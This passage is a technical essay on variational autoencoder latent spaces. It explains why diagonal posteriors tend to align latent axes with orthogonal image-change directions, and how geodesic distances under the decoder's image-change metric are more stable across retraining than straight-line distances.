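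Träuble and colleagues corrected the axes using labels for just 100 images. They fitted a linear map from the two mixed dimensions to the two factors, which lowered the score from 0.38 to 0.17 in the most strongly correlated case and from 0.26 to 0.10 in the next strongest. Another remedy was to train on pairs of images that differed in a single factor, without specifying which one. The resulting codes were often perfectly disentangled by the DCI score, however strong the correlation. Neighbouring video frames might provide such pairs if only one factor changes between them.

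### Head rotation on an assigned axis

Researchers had already used grouped images to put head rotation on a single latent dimension. In *Deep Convolutional Inverse Graphics Network* (2015), Kulkarni, Whitney and colleagues trained a VAE with 200 latent dimensions on faces rendered from a 3D model. They assigned the first three dimensions in advance to the horizontal angle of the head, its vertical angle and the direction of the light, and left the other 197 for everything else, such as identity and expression.

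Each training batch had 20 faces that differed in only one of these respects. For a batch in which only the horizontal angle changed, training went as follows:

1. The encoder computed a code for each of the 20 faces.
2. In every dimension except the first, the procedure replaced the 20 values with their average.
3. The decoder reconstructed the faces from these altered codes, so only the first dimension could account for the differences between them.
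4. The first dimension received the usual correction from the reconstruction error. The others received a small push towards their batch average, so that they would learn to ignore head angle.

Kulkarni and colleagues never gave the network the angle of any face. However, their training procedure already treated head angle as a separate factor, because they used batches in which only head angle varied and chose which latent dimension would represent it. The photographs in Frey's video were not grouped this way, and no dimension was assigned to head angle in advance.

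They also trained the same network in the ordinary way and chose the dimension that varied most when only the head turned as its closest equivalent to a head-angle slider. Changing that dimension produced much worse new views of a face than changing the assigned one. The comparison is a little unfair to the ordinary network, which may have encoded the angle accurately but spread it over several dimensions. It does fairly test whether a single dimension had come to represent head rotation without being assigned to it, and in that network none had.

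The encoder's value for the latent variable assigned to horizontal angle jumped where the face looked straight ahead, as though the network handled left and right profiles separately. A latent variable can therefore represent only head rotation and still not vary smoothly with it.

### A plain autoencoder and linear ICA

The methods so far either add a penalty to a VAE or give it some help with the factors. Nelson and colleagues instead trained a plain autoencoder, with no prior and no noise in the code, and then applied linear ICA to its codes. They varied only one setting, weight decay, which penalizes large network weights.

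They tested the result on 3D Shapes, on rendered images of a living room (Falcor3D) and a kitchen (Isaac3D), and on photographs of a robot arm (MPI3D). Their scores come from a framework called InfoMEC, whose modularity, explicitness and compactness closely parallel disentanglement, informativeness and completeness in DCI. The averages over the four datasets were:

| Model | Modularity | Explicitness | Compactness |
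|---|---|---|---|
| Plain autoencoder | 0.39 | 0.76 | 0.25 |
| Plain autoencoder + ICA | 0.65 | 0.83 | 0.40 |
| β-VAE | 0.59 | 0.81 | 0.55 |
| β-TCVAE | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.59 |
| BioAE (an autoencoder with biologically inspired constraints) | 0.54 | 0.75 | 0.36 |

The simple recipe has the best averages for modularity and explicitness but is clearly behind β-VAE and β-TCVAE on compactness. Its lead in modularity is largest on 3D Shapes, at 0.79 against 0.61 for the next best. On the robot photographs, the only real images in the four sets, it scored 0.44 and β-TCVAE scored 0.51.

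Nelson and colleagues took the numbers for the three specialised models from an earlier study and followed its protocol, which uses labels to choose the best settings. All the numbers are therefore best cases, and the problem of choosing a model without labels remains.

The theory behind the recipe assumes that the autoencoder reconstructs perfectly and that the factors are independent and not Gaussian. It also assumes that neither the decoder nor the true process that makes the images stretches or shrinks distances too much. A white square sliding across a black background meets that last condition exactly, because wherever the square is, each small step to the right turns a strip of pixels white on one side and an equal strip black on the other. Under these assumptions, the autoencoder's code approximately matches the true factors except for a rotation, a reflection or a shift. ICA then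 finds the rotation from how the codes are distributed.

That last step would fail if a VAE's codes matched its Gaussian prior perfectly, because their distribution would be the same in every direction and ICA could not identify any particular axes.

The recipe would be easy to try on Frey's frames. Linear ICA could rotate the axes of a two-dimensional code to make them as independent as possible, but the rotated axes would correspond to head angle and expression only if those two factors were independent in the video.

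## Why the axes often line up with visible factors

The main known reason why latent axes line up with visible factors more often than chance would allow is that the encoder's posterior is diagonal, which makes its noise depend on the choice of axes. Kingma and Welling justified this form by assuming that the exact posterior is roughly diagonal too. Nothing in the model makes that true in advance, but training adjusts the decoder as well as the encoder, and the lower bound is higher for a decoder whose exact posteriors are diagonal. The distribution of the codes cannot explain the alignment, because in a well-trained VAE they form a nearly round cloud, which looks much the same along any pair of axes.

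### What a 45-degree turn costs

Take a linear decoder for the two-slider face. Each unit of the head slider adds a fixed pattern of pixel changes, each unit of the smile slider adds another, and every pixel has Gaussian noise of standard deviation $s$. The exact posterior is then Gaussian. Its precision matrix (the inverse of its covariance matrix) is

$$\Lambda = I + \frac{W^{\top}W}{s^2},$$

where the two columns of $W$ are the two patterns and the $I$ comes from the prior. The off-diagonal entries are zero only if the patterns are at right angles, meaning that their pixel-by-pixel products add up to zero.

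Suppose the head and smile patterns are orthogonal, with lengths 3 and 1 in units of the pixel noise. The true posterior then has precisions of $1 + 9 = 10$ and $1 + 1 = 2$ along the axes. A diagonal approximate posterior with variances of 1/10 and 1/2 matches it exactly, so the lower bound equals $\log p(x)$.

Now turn the latent plane by 45 degrees. The precision matrix becomes

$$M\begin{pmatrix}10&0\\0&2\end{pmatrix}M^{\top}=\begin{pmatrix}6&4\\4&6\end{pmatrix}.$$

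The exact posterior is now a tilted ellipse, and a diagonal posterior cannot tilt. The best one available has a precision of 6 in each dimension, and its KL divergence from the exact posterior is

$$\tfrac12\ln\frac{6\times 6}{6\times 6-4\times 4}=\tfrac12\ln\frac{36}{20}\approx 0.29\text{ nats}.$$

Since the rotation does not change $\log p(x)$, the lower bound falls by 0.29 nats per image. The compromise posterior is also too narrow, with a variance of 0.17 in each dimension compared with 0.30 for the exact posterior. An encoder that could correlate its noise across dimensions would match the ellipse at any angle, so the bound would not fall.

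The loss depends on how different the two precisions are. The table gives it in nats per image:

| Precisions along the best axes | 0° | 5° | 15° | 30° | 45° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 2 | 0 | 0.012 | 0.091 | 0.235 | 0.294 |
| 7 and 5 | 0 | 0.0004 | 0.004 | 0.011 | 0.014 |
| 6 and 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When the precisions are equal, the exact posterior is circular, so every angle does equally well and the axes are arbitrary. Even in the top row, the loss is small near the best angle, so a training run that stops slightly early could easily end up several degrees off.

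The general condition also applies to nonlinear decoders. Kumar and Poole (2020), in *On Implicit Regularization in β-VAEs*, start from a model whose exact posterior is diagonal and ask when every rotation leaves it diagonal. With a standard Gaussian prior, this happens only if the posterior is Gaussian and has the same variance in every dimension. If all the variances differ, the only rotations that leave the lower bound unchanged are those that swap or reverse axes. The rotation that Locatello and colleagues used in their impossibility proof therefore usually changes the lower bound, even though the likelihood stays the same.

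Kumar and Poole checked this on 4,000 artificial data points with two latent variables, one of which had twice the effect of the other. They trained many VAEs for different lengths of time and measured the angle between the learned axes and the true ones. With a diagonal posterior, the runs converged to a single angle as their lower bounds rose. This is compatible with the large differences between seeds that Locatello and colleagues found. Kumar and Poole suggest that some of those runs may have stopped short of the best solution, that the scores may be sensitive to harmless changes in the code, or that the datasets were too small.

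### Linear models find principal components

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction in pixel space along which the images vary most, then the direction at right angles to it along which they vary most, and so on. The variance along each direction is its eigenvalue $\lambda$.

A linear VAE also aligns its latent axes with the principal components. Lucas, Tucker and colleagues (2019), in *Don't Blame the ELBO! A Linear VAE Perspective on Posterior Collapse*, analysed a model with a linear encoder, a linear decoder and one diagonal posterior covariance shared by all images. Maximum likelihood determines only the plane (or higher-dimensional space) that the leading components span. Maximizing the lower bound also determines the individual components, provided the eigenvalues differ. Each column of $W$ is then a principal component scaled to length $\sqrt{\lambda - s^2}$, and the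 posterior precision in that dimension is $\lambda/s^2$. In the worked example, the variance of the faces is therefore 10 times that of the pixel noise along one component and twice that of the pixel noise along the other.

Lucas and colleagues also proved that the lower bound adds no local maxima beyond those of the likelihood itself. If the columns of $W$ are not at right angles to each other, some tiny rotation improves the bound, so the model is not at a local maximum. This generally does not hold if the encoder is nonlinear, even if the decoder is linear.

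The length $\sqrt{\lambda - s^2}$ also gives the exact threshold at which a latent dimension becomes worth using, because $\lambda$ has to exceed $s^2$. Using a dimension raises the log-likelihood per image by

$$\tfrac12\left(\frac{\lambda}{s^2}-1-\ln\frac{\lambda}{s^2}\right),$$

which is 3.35 nats when the variance is 10 times the noise, 0.15 when it is twice the noise, and zero when they are equal. The model treats anything weaker than the noise as noise. This would explain why VAEs with Gaussian decoders tend to ignore features that occupy few pixels.

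Fixing $s$ too high loses real directions in this way. Lucas and colleagues saw the same effect in deep VAEs with 200 latent dimensions trained on MNIST. About 90 per cent of the dimensions were inactive when the noise variance was fixed at 10, 27 per cent at 1, 3 per cent at 0.1, and none at 0.01. In the linear model, learning the noise level along with the weights removes the problem, because the noise can shrink until encoding the weaker directions improves the training objective. Learning the noise level helped less reliably in the deep models. Kingma and Welling's decoder for the faces learned its noise level.

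### Deep decoders, one point at a time

A deep decoder has no single matrix $W$, but near any one code it behaves roughly like a linear map, given by its Jacobian $J$. Rolínek, Zietlow and Martius (2018), in *Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)*, use this to extend the argument. The encoder's noise $\epsilon$ shifts the decoded picture by about $J\epsilon$, and the average squared shift is

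$$\mathbb{E}\,\|J\epsilon\|^2=\sum_j \|c_j\|^2\sigma_j^2,$$

where $c_j$ is the Jacobian's column for dimension $j$. The network would like every $\sigma_j$ to be tiny, but the KL term charges for that. When the noise is narrow, the charge depends almost entirely on the product of the variances. For a given charge, the shift is smallest when every term in the sum is equal, so a dimension with a strong effect on the picture gets proportionally narrower noise.

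The remaining quantity to minimise is the product of the column lengths. In two dimensions, the columns span a parallelogram whose area does not change when the latent plane is rotated. The product of the lengths equals this area if the columns are at right angles and exceeds it otherwise. In the worked example, the lengths are 3 and 1, so their product is 3. After the 45-degree turn, both lengths are $\sqrt5$ and their product is 5, so the minimum damage from the noise rises by two thirds.

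The argument is approximate in several places. It assumes that each dimension is either inactive or has a variance far below 1. This seems a fair description of training, since the simplified KL term stayed within 3 per cent of the true one for over 90 per cent of the training time on every dataset that Rolínek and colleagues tried. It treats the decoder as linear across the width of the noise. It also chooses the best rotation for each image separately, while a real network has to use the same weights for all of them. Finally, the main theorem takes the logarithm of each image's error before adding the errors up, which the real training objective does not do. (For a single image, they show that the conclusion holds without the logarithm.)

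Rolínek and colleagues measured how far the decoder's columns were from being orthogonal, where 0 is perfect. They included models whose encoders could correlate their noise freely, and they scored disentanglement with a variant of MIG.

| | Distance from orthogonality, dSprites | Disentanglement, dSprites | Distance from orthogonality, MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| β-VAE | 0.76 | 0.33 ± 0.15 | |
| Plain VAE | 1.08 | 0.21 ± 0.10 | 1.59 |
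| Plain autoencoder | 1.62 | 0.09 ± 0.04 | 1.83 |
| Correlated noise allowed | 1.73 | 0.12 ± 0.06 | 1.93 |
| Random decoder | 1.86 | | 2.11 |

On dSprites, letting the noise correlate undid nearly all of the alignment. On MNIST the effect was in the same direction but much weaker. The plain VAE's columns were only about a quarter of the way from random to orthogonal, so the tendency is real but one shouldn't expect tidy axes from it on handwritten digits. (These models had six latent dimensions, and a model with two might do better.)

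Kumar and Poole found further evidence that the noise is responsible. They let the noise correlate within groups of latent dimensions but not between groups. On MNIST, decoder columns from different groups then tended towards right angles, while the theory does not constrain the angles within a group. Their derivation also covers decoders that output one probability per pixel, as the digit model does. For these decoders, the columns have to be at right angles after each pixel is weighted by how sharply its log-probability responds to a change. Their approximation is most accurate when the posteriors are narrow. It also ignores the decoder's curvature, which is harmless for piecewise linear networks but less so for the smooth tanh units used in the 2014 experiments.

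### Decoders with almost no noise

Reizinger, Gresele and colleagues (2022), in *Embrace the Gap*, made the argument exact in a limiting case. As the decoder's noise shrinks towards zero and the encoder is as good as it can be, the lower bound approaches

$$\log p(x)-\Big(\sum_k \ln\|c_k\|-\ln|\det J|\Big).$$

The bracket is zero if the columns are orthogonal and positive otherwise. It is the logarithm of the ratio that Rolínek and colleagues minimise, which is the product of the columns' lengths divided by the volume they span. For the turned face it is $\ln(5/3)$, or 0.51 nats. The earlier figure of 0.29 was lower because the smile slider's effect on the pixels was barely larger than the noise. If the noise in that example were a tenth as large, the loss would already be 0.51.

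In experiments on synthetic and image data, Reizinger and colleagues found that VAEs recovered the true factors when those factors changed the data in perpendicular directions.

The proof makes strong assumptions. There must be as many latent dimensions as pixels, the decoder must be reversible with bounded derivatives, and the encoder must be able to represent any mean and variance for each image. The theorem does not cover a model with 560 pixels and two latent dimensions, which falls far short of the first condition. I do not expect the extra pixels to overturn the result for a smooth decoder, because they make no difference in the linear case, where only the lengths of the decoder matrix's columns and the angle between them matter. Simon and colleagues also credit a 2024 analysis by Carl Allen with proving the link between diagonal posteriors and orthogonal Jacobians.

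### When right angles miss the factors

These arguments concern only the size and direction of pixel changes, not what a factor means. They therefore give a reason to expect the axes to line up with the true factors only if those factors change the pixels in directions at right angles to each other and by clearly different amounts.

Rolínek and colleagues tested the second requirement with points from a flat rectangle tilted in three-dimensional space, with position along each side as a factor. When the sides were equally long, the learned axes pointed in arbitrary directions that varied between runs, and the disentanglement score averaged 0.51 ± 0.28. The score rose to 0.76 ± 0.25 when one side was 1.2 times as long as the other, and to 0.98 ± 0.06 at 1.5 times. PCA can't identify the directions of a square's sides either, because a square has the same variance in every direction.

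In a 2021 follow-up, Zietlow and colleagues tested the same idea on standard image sets. They altered the images slightly so that the directions of greatest variance no longer matched the factors, and disentanglement scores dropped. Santamaria, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On Color Alignment in VAE Latent Spaces and Its Applications*, summarize the finding as showing that disentanglement occurs only when the data's variance structure matches the factors that generated the data.

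The linear face shows how a small alteration can do this. Suppose someone adds a faint background glow to every photograph, which brightens as the head turns right and also as the smile widens. Let the glow contribute a pattern of length 2 per unit of either slider. Head angle and smile are still independent, and both are still as visible as before. But the matrix $W^{\top}W/s^2$ changes from one with 9 and 1 on the diagonal to

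$$\begin{pmatrix}13&4\\4&5\end{pmatrix},$$

and the best axes are now 22.5 degrees away from the factors. A unit step along the first axis moves the head slider by 0.92 and the smile slider by 0.38. A model that kept the original axes would lose 0.11 nats per image.

### A theorem based on right angles

Simon and colleagues define a factor as something that changes the image in a direction at right angles to the changes caused by every other factor, from any starting point. They prove that if two models with factors of this kind generate the same distribution of images, their latent dimensions are the same except for order, direction and scale. The main version of the theorem requires two assumptions.

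The *local* assumption is that the columns of the decoder's Jacobian are orthogonal at every point. It also has a technical second part about the rotation between the column directions of two models that generate the same images. If this rotation stays fixed, to every order, when any one factor varies alone, it must also stay fixed when several vary together. Simon and colleagues defend this by arguing that an effect that belonged to a group of factors, but to none of its members, would not be due to any factor.

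The *global* assumption is that every combination of factor values within a bounded range can occur. The factors may still be correlated. Frey could smile less often when facing left, as long as he sometimes smiled in that pose. Orthogonality alone would not be enough. For example, one can give the position of a ball on a rectangular field as distances along the two sides, or as a distance and a direction from some point on the field. Both systems have orthogonal columns, but in the second the largest distances occur only in the directions of the corners, so some combinations of distance and direction are impossible.

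The proof compares the codes of the two models. After a suitable stretching of each axis, both sets of codes fill a box, and a smooth, reversible map connects them. Such a map sends corners to corners and edges to edges. Because the columns of both decoders are orthogonal, the map can only stretch the axes, rotate, and stretch again. Along an edge of the box, the rotation can only swap or reverse axes. The technical condition, that the functions are analytic, extends this from a corner into the interior, because an analytic function's behaviour near one point determines it everywhere.

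Another version of the theorem allows factors with an unbounded range, but the factors must be independent, at most one can be Gaussian, and each must be well behaved at the extremes of its range.

The theorem is compatible with the impossibility result, although Simon and colleagues present it as a challenge. Locatello and colleagues allowed any decoder, while Simon and colleagues rule most of them out to get their result. The turned face is one of those excluded, because its two columns are no longer at right angles. So the theorem adds an assumption about how factors act on images, which is the kind of bias that Locatello and colleagues said any successful method would need. Real factors may or may not satisfy this assumption, which Simon and colleagues describe as a criterion for choosing a representation rather than a property to verify in a dataset.

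The theorem also does not directly cover an ordinary VAE. If the two patterns of the linear face were equally long, rotating the decoder would still leave its columns orthogonal, so orthogonality alone would not fix the axes. In the theorem, they are then fixed by either the corners of the box or the non-Gaussian shape of the factors, and a standard Gaussian prior provides neither.

To test the theory, Simon and colleagues trained 720 normalising flows on artificial data with three, six or nine factors, half of them with a penalty on non-orthogonal columns. All fitted the data about equally well, but only those with the penalty generally recovered the factors. With six independent factors, DCI disentanglement was 0.15 without the penalty and 0.89 with it. On the same task, a VAE scored 0.48 and a β-TCVAE 0.68, as one would expect if their diagonal posteriors also favour orthogonal columns,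 but less strongly.

The artificial data were built to satisfy the assumptions, but some runs still failed because the latent space folded over itself. Adding a penalty during training reduced this problem, but the penalty relied on some knowledge of the region the codes should fill. It also requires the full Jacobian at every training step, which takes too much computation for images.

### Replacing the diagonal posterior

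For images, Simon and colleagues ran the opposite experiment. They took a β-VAE, which already has a diagonal posterior, and replaced that posterior with a flexible one built from a normalising flow. The rest of the architecture and the training procedure stayed the same. A flexible posterior can help the codes match the prior more closely, so if independence between dimensions were the main cause of disentanglement, the scores should have gone up. Over ten seeds per model, they fell:

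| | Diagonal posterior | Flexible posterior |
|---|---|---|
| DCI, dSprites | 0.19 ± 0.10 | 0.10 ± 0.03 |
| DCI, 3D Shapes | 0.53 ± 0.30 | 0.18 ± 0.04 |
| MIG, dSprites | 0.11 ± 0.07 | 0.04 ± 0.02 |
| MIG, 3D Shapes | 0.23 ± 0.18 | 0.06 ± 0.02 |

The drop is clear on 3D Shapes. On dSprites the ranges overlap, so some diagonal models did no better than flexible ones. But if the spreads are standard deviations across seeds, the average DCI scores still differ by nearly three standard errors. The diagonal posterior seems to allow axes that line up with visible factors without guaranteeing them, since on 3D Shapes some runs with it scored high and others low, while the flexible models consistently scored poorly.

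A flow posterior can be curved as well as tilted, and it may be harder to train, so the experiment changes more than the orientation of the noise. The correlated-noise models of Rolínek and colleagues are a narrower test, since their posteriors were still Gaussian and could tilt but not curve. The results of both tests agree, which makes the case that the diagonal posterior explains the alignment fairly strong on these datasets.

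### Colour axes in image generators

Most of this evidence comes from synthetic images, but we can also test photographs using colour, because its main directions of variation are well known. Removing the correlations between the colour signals in natural scenes gives one axis for brightness and two for opponent colours, red against green and blue against yellow. An encoder that follows principal components should find these three axes.

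Santamaria and colleagues looked for them in the autoencoders of text-to-image systems, including several versions of Stable Diffusion and FLUX, and in smaller models they trained themselves. The latent space of such a model is a small grid with several numbers, called channels, at each position. They encoded a photograph, added the same amount to one channel at every position, and decoded the result. Small additions changed the colour but not the content, while larger ones also altered edges and textures, so the channels that control colour also carry other information.

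In models with exactly three channels, one channel controlled brightness and the other two followed the opponent-colour axes closely. In models with more channels, a single channel usually shifted the image towards a mixture of colours instead, and several channels could have similar effects. Santamaria and colleagues could still recover the brightness and opponent-colour directions, but only by applying PCA to the colour changes that each channel produced.

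The three-channel VAE behaved as Rolínek and colleagues would predict. However, the axes of a plain three-channel autoencoder lined up in the same way, even though it has no encoder noise or KL term. Santamaria and colleagues acknowledge that the diagonal-posterior argument cannot explain this, and they point to earlier networks without a VAE objective that also developed opponent-colour axes. Something else, perhaps the architecture or the optimiser, must be able to align axes with the main directions of variation.

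The commercial models are also a weak test of the argument. Their developers typically multiply the KL term by about one millionth and add other training losses to sharpen the pictures. Rolínek and colleagues found that the pressure towards orthogonal columns becomes negligible when the weight on the KL term is too small, so mixed channels in these models are unsurprising. The study gives some evidence that VAEs consistently encode the large directions of variation in natural images, but weaker evidence that the diagonal posterior puts each one on its own axis.

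### What this predicts for the face map

If the argument is right, the axes for Frey's face should follow the largest pixel changes that are at right angles to each other. The largest is probably the change from turning his head. Its size depends on the pixels that move and on how far Frey turned during the video, because the prior gives every latent dimension the same spread. The second axis should then follow the largest remaining change at right angles to the first, which in this video is probably mostly expression.

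Turning and smiling affect many of the same pixels, so their patterns are unlikely to be exactly at right angles. Suppose the angle between them is 60 degrees and the lengths are again 3 and 1. The best axes are then about 10 degrees away from the factors. A unit step along the first axis moves the head slider by 0.98 and the smile slider by 0.18, so a viewer would see almost pure turning. A unit step along the second moves the smile slider by 0.98 and the head slider by −0.18. Turning changes the pixels three times as much as smiling does, so some turning would be visible between neighbouring faces on that axis.

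In this calculation, the expression axis looks more mixed than the rotation axis. The textbook's caption suggests the opposite, but only weakly, because the evidence is a single adverb that qualifies the rotation axis and not the expression axis.

If the two patterns were equally long and still 60 degrees apart, the best axes would be at 45 degrees to the factors, and each would combine turning and smiling equally. The map should therefore show rotation on one axis and expression on the other only if turning is clearly the stronger pattern. This prediction also applies only locally, because the strongest change near a frontal face may differ from the strongest near a profile. An axis could show mainly rotation in one part of the map and something else in another.

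The argument doesn't determine which factor runs horizontally, because swapping the axes leaves the training objective unchanged. It does suggest that, apart from such swaps, different seeds should produce the same axes if one factor dominates. One could check this by training several seeds on Frey's frames with a diagonal posterior and several more with correlated noise. If the diagonal posterior aligned the face map, the axes should agree across seeds in the first group and point in all directions in the second.

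## What distances, paths and shapes in latent space mean

Even if its axes mean nothing, the face map can be useful. Someone might judge how alike two faces are by the distance between them, follow a path from one to the other, or study the overall layout. Rotating the latent plane by 45 degrees changes the meaning of each axis but not the distance between any two codes, whereas the twist that turned straight traversals into spirals changes distances too. Even within one model, the distance between two codes is a poor guide to how much the image changes between them.

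### Equal steps, unequal changes

A small step $dz$ in the latent space changes the decoder's output by about $J\,dz$, where $J$ is the decoder's Jacobian. Squaring that change in each pixel and adding up gives

$$\|J\,dz\|^2 = dz^{\top}J^{\top}J\,dz.$$

The matrix $J^{\top}J$ is the *image-change metric*, which is $2 \times 2$ for a two-dimensional code. Its diagonal entries are the squared lengths of the Jacobian's columns, and its off-diagonal entries are zero if the columns are orthogonal.

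In the linear model of the two-slider face, the head column has length 3, the smile column has length 1, and the two are orthogonal. A step of 0.1 therefore changes the image by 0.3 along the head slider, by 0.1 along the smile slider, and by 0.22 in the direction halfway between them. Of two codes, the one closer to a given face on the map can even produce the image that differs more from it. The code $(1,0)$ is closer to $(0,0)$ than $(0,2)$ is, but its image differs from the face at $(0,0)$ by 3, while the image at $(0,2)$ differs by only 2.

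With a deep decoder, the metric also varies from place to place, so a centimetre on the map can mean a large change in the decoded image in one region and almost none in another. *Latent Space Oddity* (Arvanitidis, Hansen and Hauberg, 2017) adds that latent distances have no physical units and depend on details of the networks. On the printed face map, the inverse-CDF spacing distorts distances further. The simplest remedy for this is to ignore the spacing and subtract neighbouring pictures pixel by pixel.

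The encoder's noise is narrower on sliders that change the image more, so its width gives a rough idea of the metric. In the linear face, moving a slider by one unit changes the image by 3 for the head and 1 for the smile. Moving each slider by one standard deviation of its noise changes the image by 0.95 and 0.71, which are much closer to equal.

The metric measures changes in pixels, which may not match what people notice. A slight change of lighting over the whole face can count as a larger change than a closed eye. *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* (2026) notes that pixel distances match human perception poorly and respond strongly to changes too small to see. A metric can instead compare images by the internal features of an ordinary classifier, but small adversarial changes can fool such classifiers, and a metric built on them has the same weakness.

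### Shortest paths by image change

The length of a path $z(t)$, measured by image change, is the sum of all its small steps:

$$L = \int_0^1 \sqrt{\dot z^{\top}J^{\top}J\,\dot z}\;dt.$$

A *geodesic* is a path that no small adjustment can shorten, and the shortest path between two codes is a geodesic. The shortest path through pixel space is a cross-fade. Halfway through a cross-fade from Frey looking left to Frey looking right, both faces are visible at once. A geodesic passes only through images that the decoder can generate, so in a good model the images along it show Frey's head turning instead.

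Shao, Kumar and Fletcher (2017), in *The Riemannian Geometry of Deep Generative Models*, compute geodesics as follows:

1. Draw a straight line between the two codes and divide it into short steps.
2. Decode every point and add up the squared differences between neighbouring images.
3. Keep the two ends fixed and move the points in between, a little at a time, to reduce the sum.

Squaring the differences penalises large jumps, so the finished path changes the image at a steady rate.

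Measured by how much the image changes, a straight line in latent space can be much longer than the geodesic. In the twisted version of the face model, setting the first slider to 1 gives a frowning face, and setting it to 3 gives a broadly smiling one. Both faces look straight ahead. Along the straight line between these codes, the head swings far to the left and back, and the total image change is about 14. Along the geodesic, only the smile changes, and the total is 4.

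Geodesics that use only the decoder's average output have a serious problem with holes in the data, because the output may barely change across a wide gap, making the gap a cheap shortcut. Arvanitidis and colleagues therefore include the decoder's uncertainty. Their decoder gives each pixel a mean $\mu(z)$ and a noise level $\sigma(z)$, so that an image is $\mu(z) + \sigma(z)\epsilon$. If $\epsilon$ stays fixed during a small step, the noise contributes to the change wherever $\sigma$ changes. Averaging over $\epsilon$ removes the cross terms, because $\epsilon$ has mean zero, and leaves

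$$\mathbb{E}[J^{\top}J] = J_\mu^{\top}J_\mu + J_\sigma^{\top}J_\sigma.$$

If a step changes one pixel's mean by 0.3 and its noise level by 0.4, the expected squared change is $0.09 + 0.16 = 0.25$. The step's length is then 0.5, instead of the 0.3 from the mean alone.

This helps only if the noise level rises where there are no data. A constant noise level adds nothing, and Arvanitidis and colleagues found in an informal survey that public VAE code commonly fixes it at one. An ordinary network for $\sigma$ is little better, because its output is arbitrary away from the data. They instead train the VAE first, find cluster centres among the encoded images, and then fit a noise model whose precision falls towards zero with distance from those centres. The noise then rises away from the data, so shortest paths tend to stay near the data.

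They tested the resulting distances by clustering handwritten digits. For each of three sets of three digits, they trained a VAE on 1,000 images per digit and grouped the codes without using labels. The table shows how well the groups matched the digits, using the F-measure, for which 100 per cent is perfect:

| Digits | Straight-line distance | Geodesic distance |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2 | 77.6 ± 0.9% | 94.3 ± 1.1% |
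| 3, 4, 7 | 77.8 ± 0.9% | 89.5 ± 1.6% |
| 5, 6, 9 | 64.9 ± 1.0% | 81.1 ± 2.5% |

These improvements are large, but the comparison does not separate the effects of the metric's two parts. Some of the gain probably comes from the noise model, which makes paths through the sparse areas between clusters longer. *Geodesic Calculus on Implicitly Defined Latent Manifolds* (2025) also argues that a metric from the decoder is not enough without information about where the data lie. It adds that geodesics that rely on a penalty for leaving the data typically stay only near the data and can still stray.

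### How curved the learned maps are

Shao and colleagues, however, concluded that straight latent lines come close to geodesics in the VAEs they trained on photographs, because the surfaces these decoders generate have very little curvature. They first trained a VAE on points from a saddle-shaped surface, where the geodesic between two distant points was about 35 per cent shorter than the decoded straight line. They then trained VAEs with 32 latent dimensions on photographs of celebrities (CelebA) and of house numbers (SVHN). In these VAEs the geodesics were shorter by a smaller margin, and the images along the two kinds of path looked much the same.

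Curvature here depends only on distances measured along the surface. A sheet of paper stays flat when rolled up, because rolling does not change those distances. So a flat surface can bend through pixel space, and its latent coordinates can still distort distances. The linear face and its twisted version generate the same flat surface, but straight latent lines are geodesics in the linear model and long detours in the twisted one. Path-length comparisons are therefore better evidence than low curvature that straight latent lines are close to geodesics.

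Shao and colleagues also checked whether geodesic distances group similar images better. They took 400 celebrity photographs in four equal groups, by hair colour and whether the mouth was open, and 500 house-number images in ten equal groups, by digit. Their score is one minus the share of all squared distances that falls within groups. It looks high, but it would be high even if the distances had nothing to do with the groups, because most pairs of images belong to different groups. The last column gives that baseline, which follows from the group sizes:

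| | Geodesic | Straight line | Unrelated distances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Celebrity faces | 0.778 | 0.764 | 0.752 |
| House numbers | 0.9025 | 0.9021 | 0.9018 |

For the faces, geodesic distance roughly doubles a small advantage over the baseline. For the house numbers, neither distance reveals much about the digit.

The two papers differ on how much geodesics matter in practice. Arvanitidis and colleagues found large gains from using them and abrupt changes along straight lines between digits, while Shao and colleagues found little difference. But they measured different things, because Shao and colleagues used only the decoder's average output, which does not penalize paths that cross holes. Their latent spaces also had 32 dimensions, while the digit maps that Arvanitidis and colleagues plot have two. The faces they studied also do not fall into separate classes as digits do.

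A later experiment suggests that the data and the model matter more than the uncertainty term. Syrota, Zainchkovskyy and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Metric Structures of Deep Latent Variable Models*, included decoder uncertainty when they computed geodesics for CelebA faces in a model with 64 latent dimensions. In the example they show, the images along the geodesic and the straight line are still nearly identical. Straight lines may therefore be good enough for interpolating between faces, but they are riskier on a two-dimensional map of digits.

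### Distances that survive retraining

Syrota and colleagues used geodesics mainly to find out what one can learn from a latent space whose coordinates are arbitrary. They proved that if two models generate exactly the same distribution of images, the geodesic distance between the codes of any two images is the same in both models. Angles, areas and volumes are also the same when measured with the image-change metric.

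This is because both decoders produce the same surface of images and differ only in the latent coordinates they assign to its points. Similarly, two map projections may put Paris and Lyon at different distances on paper, but the road between them has the same length. The frowning and smiling faces are 2 units apart in the twisted model's latent space and 4 apart in the original's, but they are 4 apart in both models when distance is measured by how much the image changes.

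The theorem assumes that

- the latent space is compact, which in practice means keeping to a finite region of it;
- no two codes produce the same image;
- the decoder is smooth, and every small step in the code changes the image;
- all the decoders under comparison can produce the same set of images.

The usual training of a VAE does not ensure that different codes produce different images, so the theorem does not automatically apply to VAEs. Some other generative models, such as normalising flows, satisfy this condition by design. Two real training runs also never produce exactly the same distribution, so in practice we can expect geodesic distances to be more stable between runs than straight-line distances, but not identical.

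To test this, Syrota and colleagues trained 30 models from different seeds and measured the distances between the same 100 pairs of test images in each. For every pair, they divided the standard deviation across models by the mean. They did this for a two-dimensional model of three digits, with a decoder built to satisfy the assumptions, and for the CelebA model, whose decoder might give two codes the same image. Geodesic distances varied less in both cases, with t-statistics of −8.64 for the digits and −22.33 for the faces. (The reported p-values of 1.00 look alarming, but they arise because the test took "geodesic distances vary less" as its null hypothesis.)

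The direction of the result is convincing, but the t-statistics probably overstate its certainty, because all 100 pairs come from the same 30 models. The geodesics used an ensemble of eight decoders, which may itself have averaged out some of the variation between runs.

Straight-line distances have the same guarantee only under a much stronger condition. Syrota and colleagues prove that the generated surface must be flat and that the codes must be fixed except for shifts, rotations and reflections. Geodesic distances avoid this restriction, but each one requires a separate optimisation and depends on how images are compared.

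Geodesic distances are statistically identifiable, in the terms of Nelson and colleagues, because equivalent models agree on them. We can therefore meaningfully ask how different two of Frey's faces are according to the model. But these distances don't give the latent space a preferred set of axes, so they can't show that one axis is head rotation. If someone marked the path along which the head turns and the path along which the smile widens, all equivalent models would also agree on the angle at which the two paths cross.

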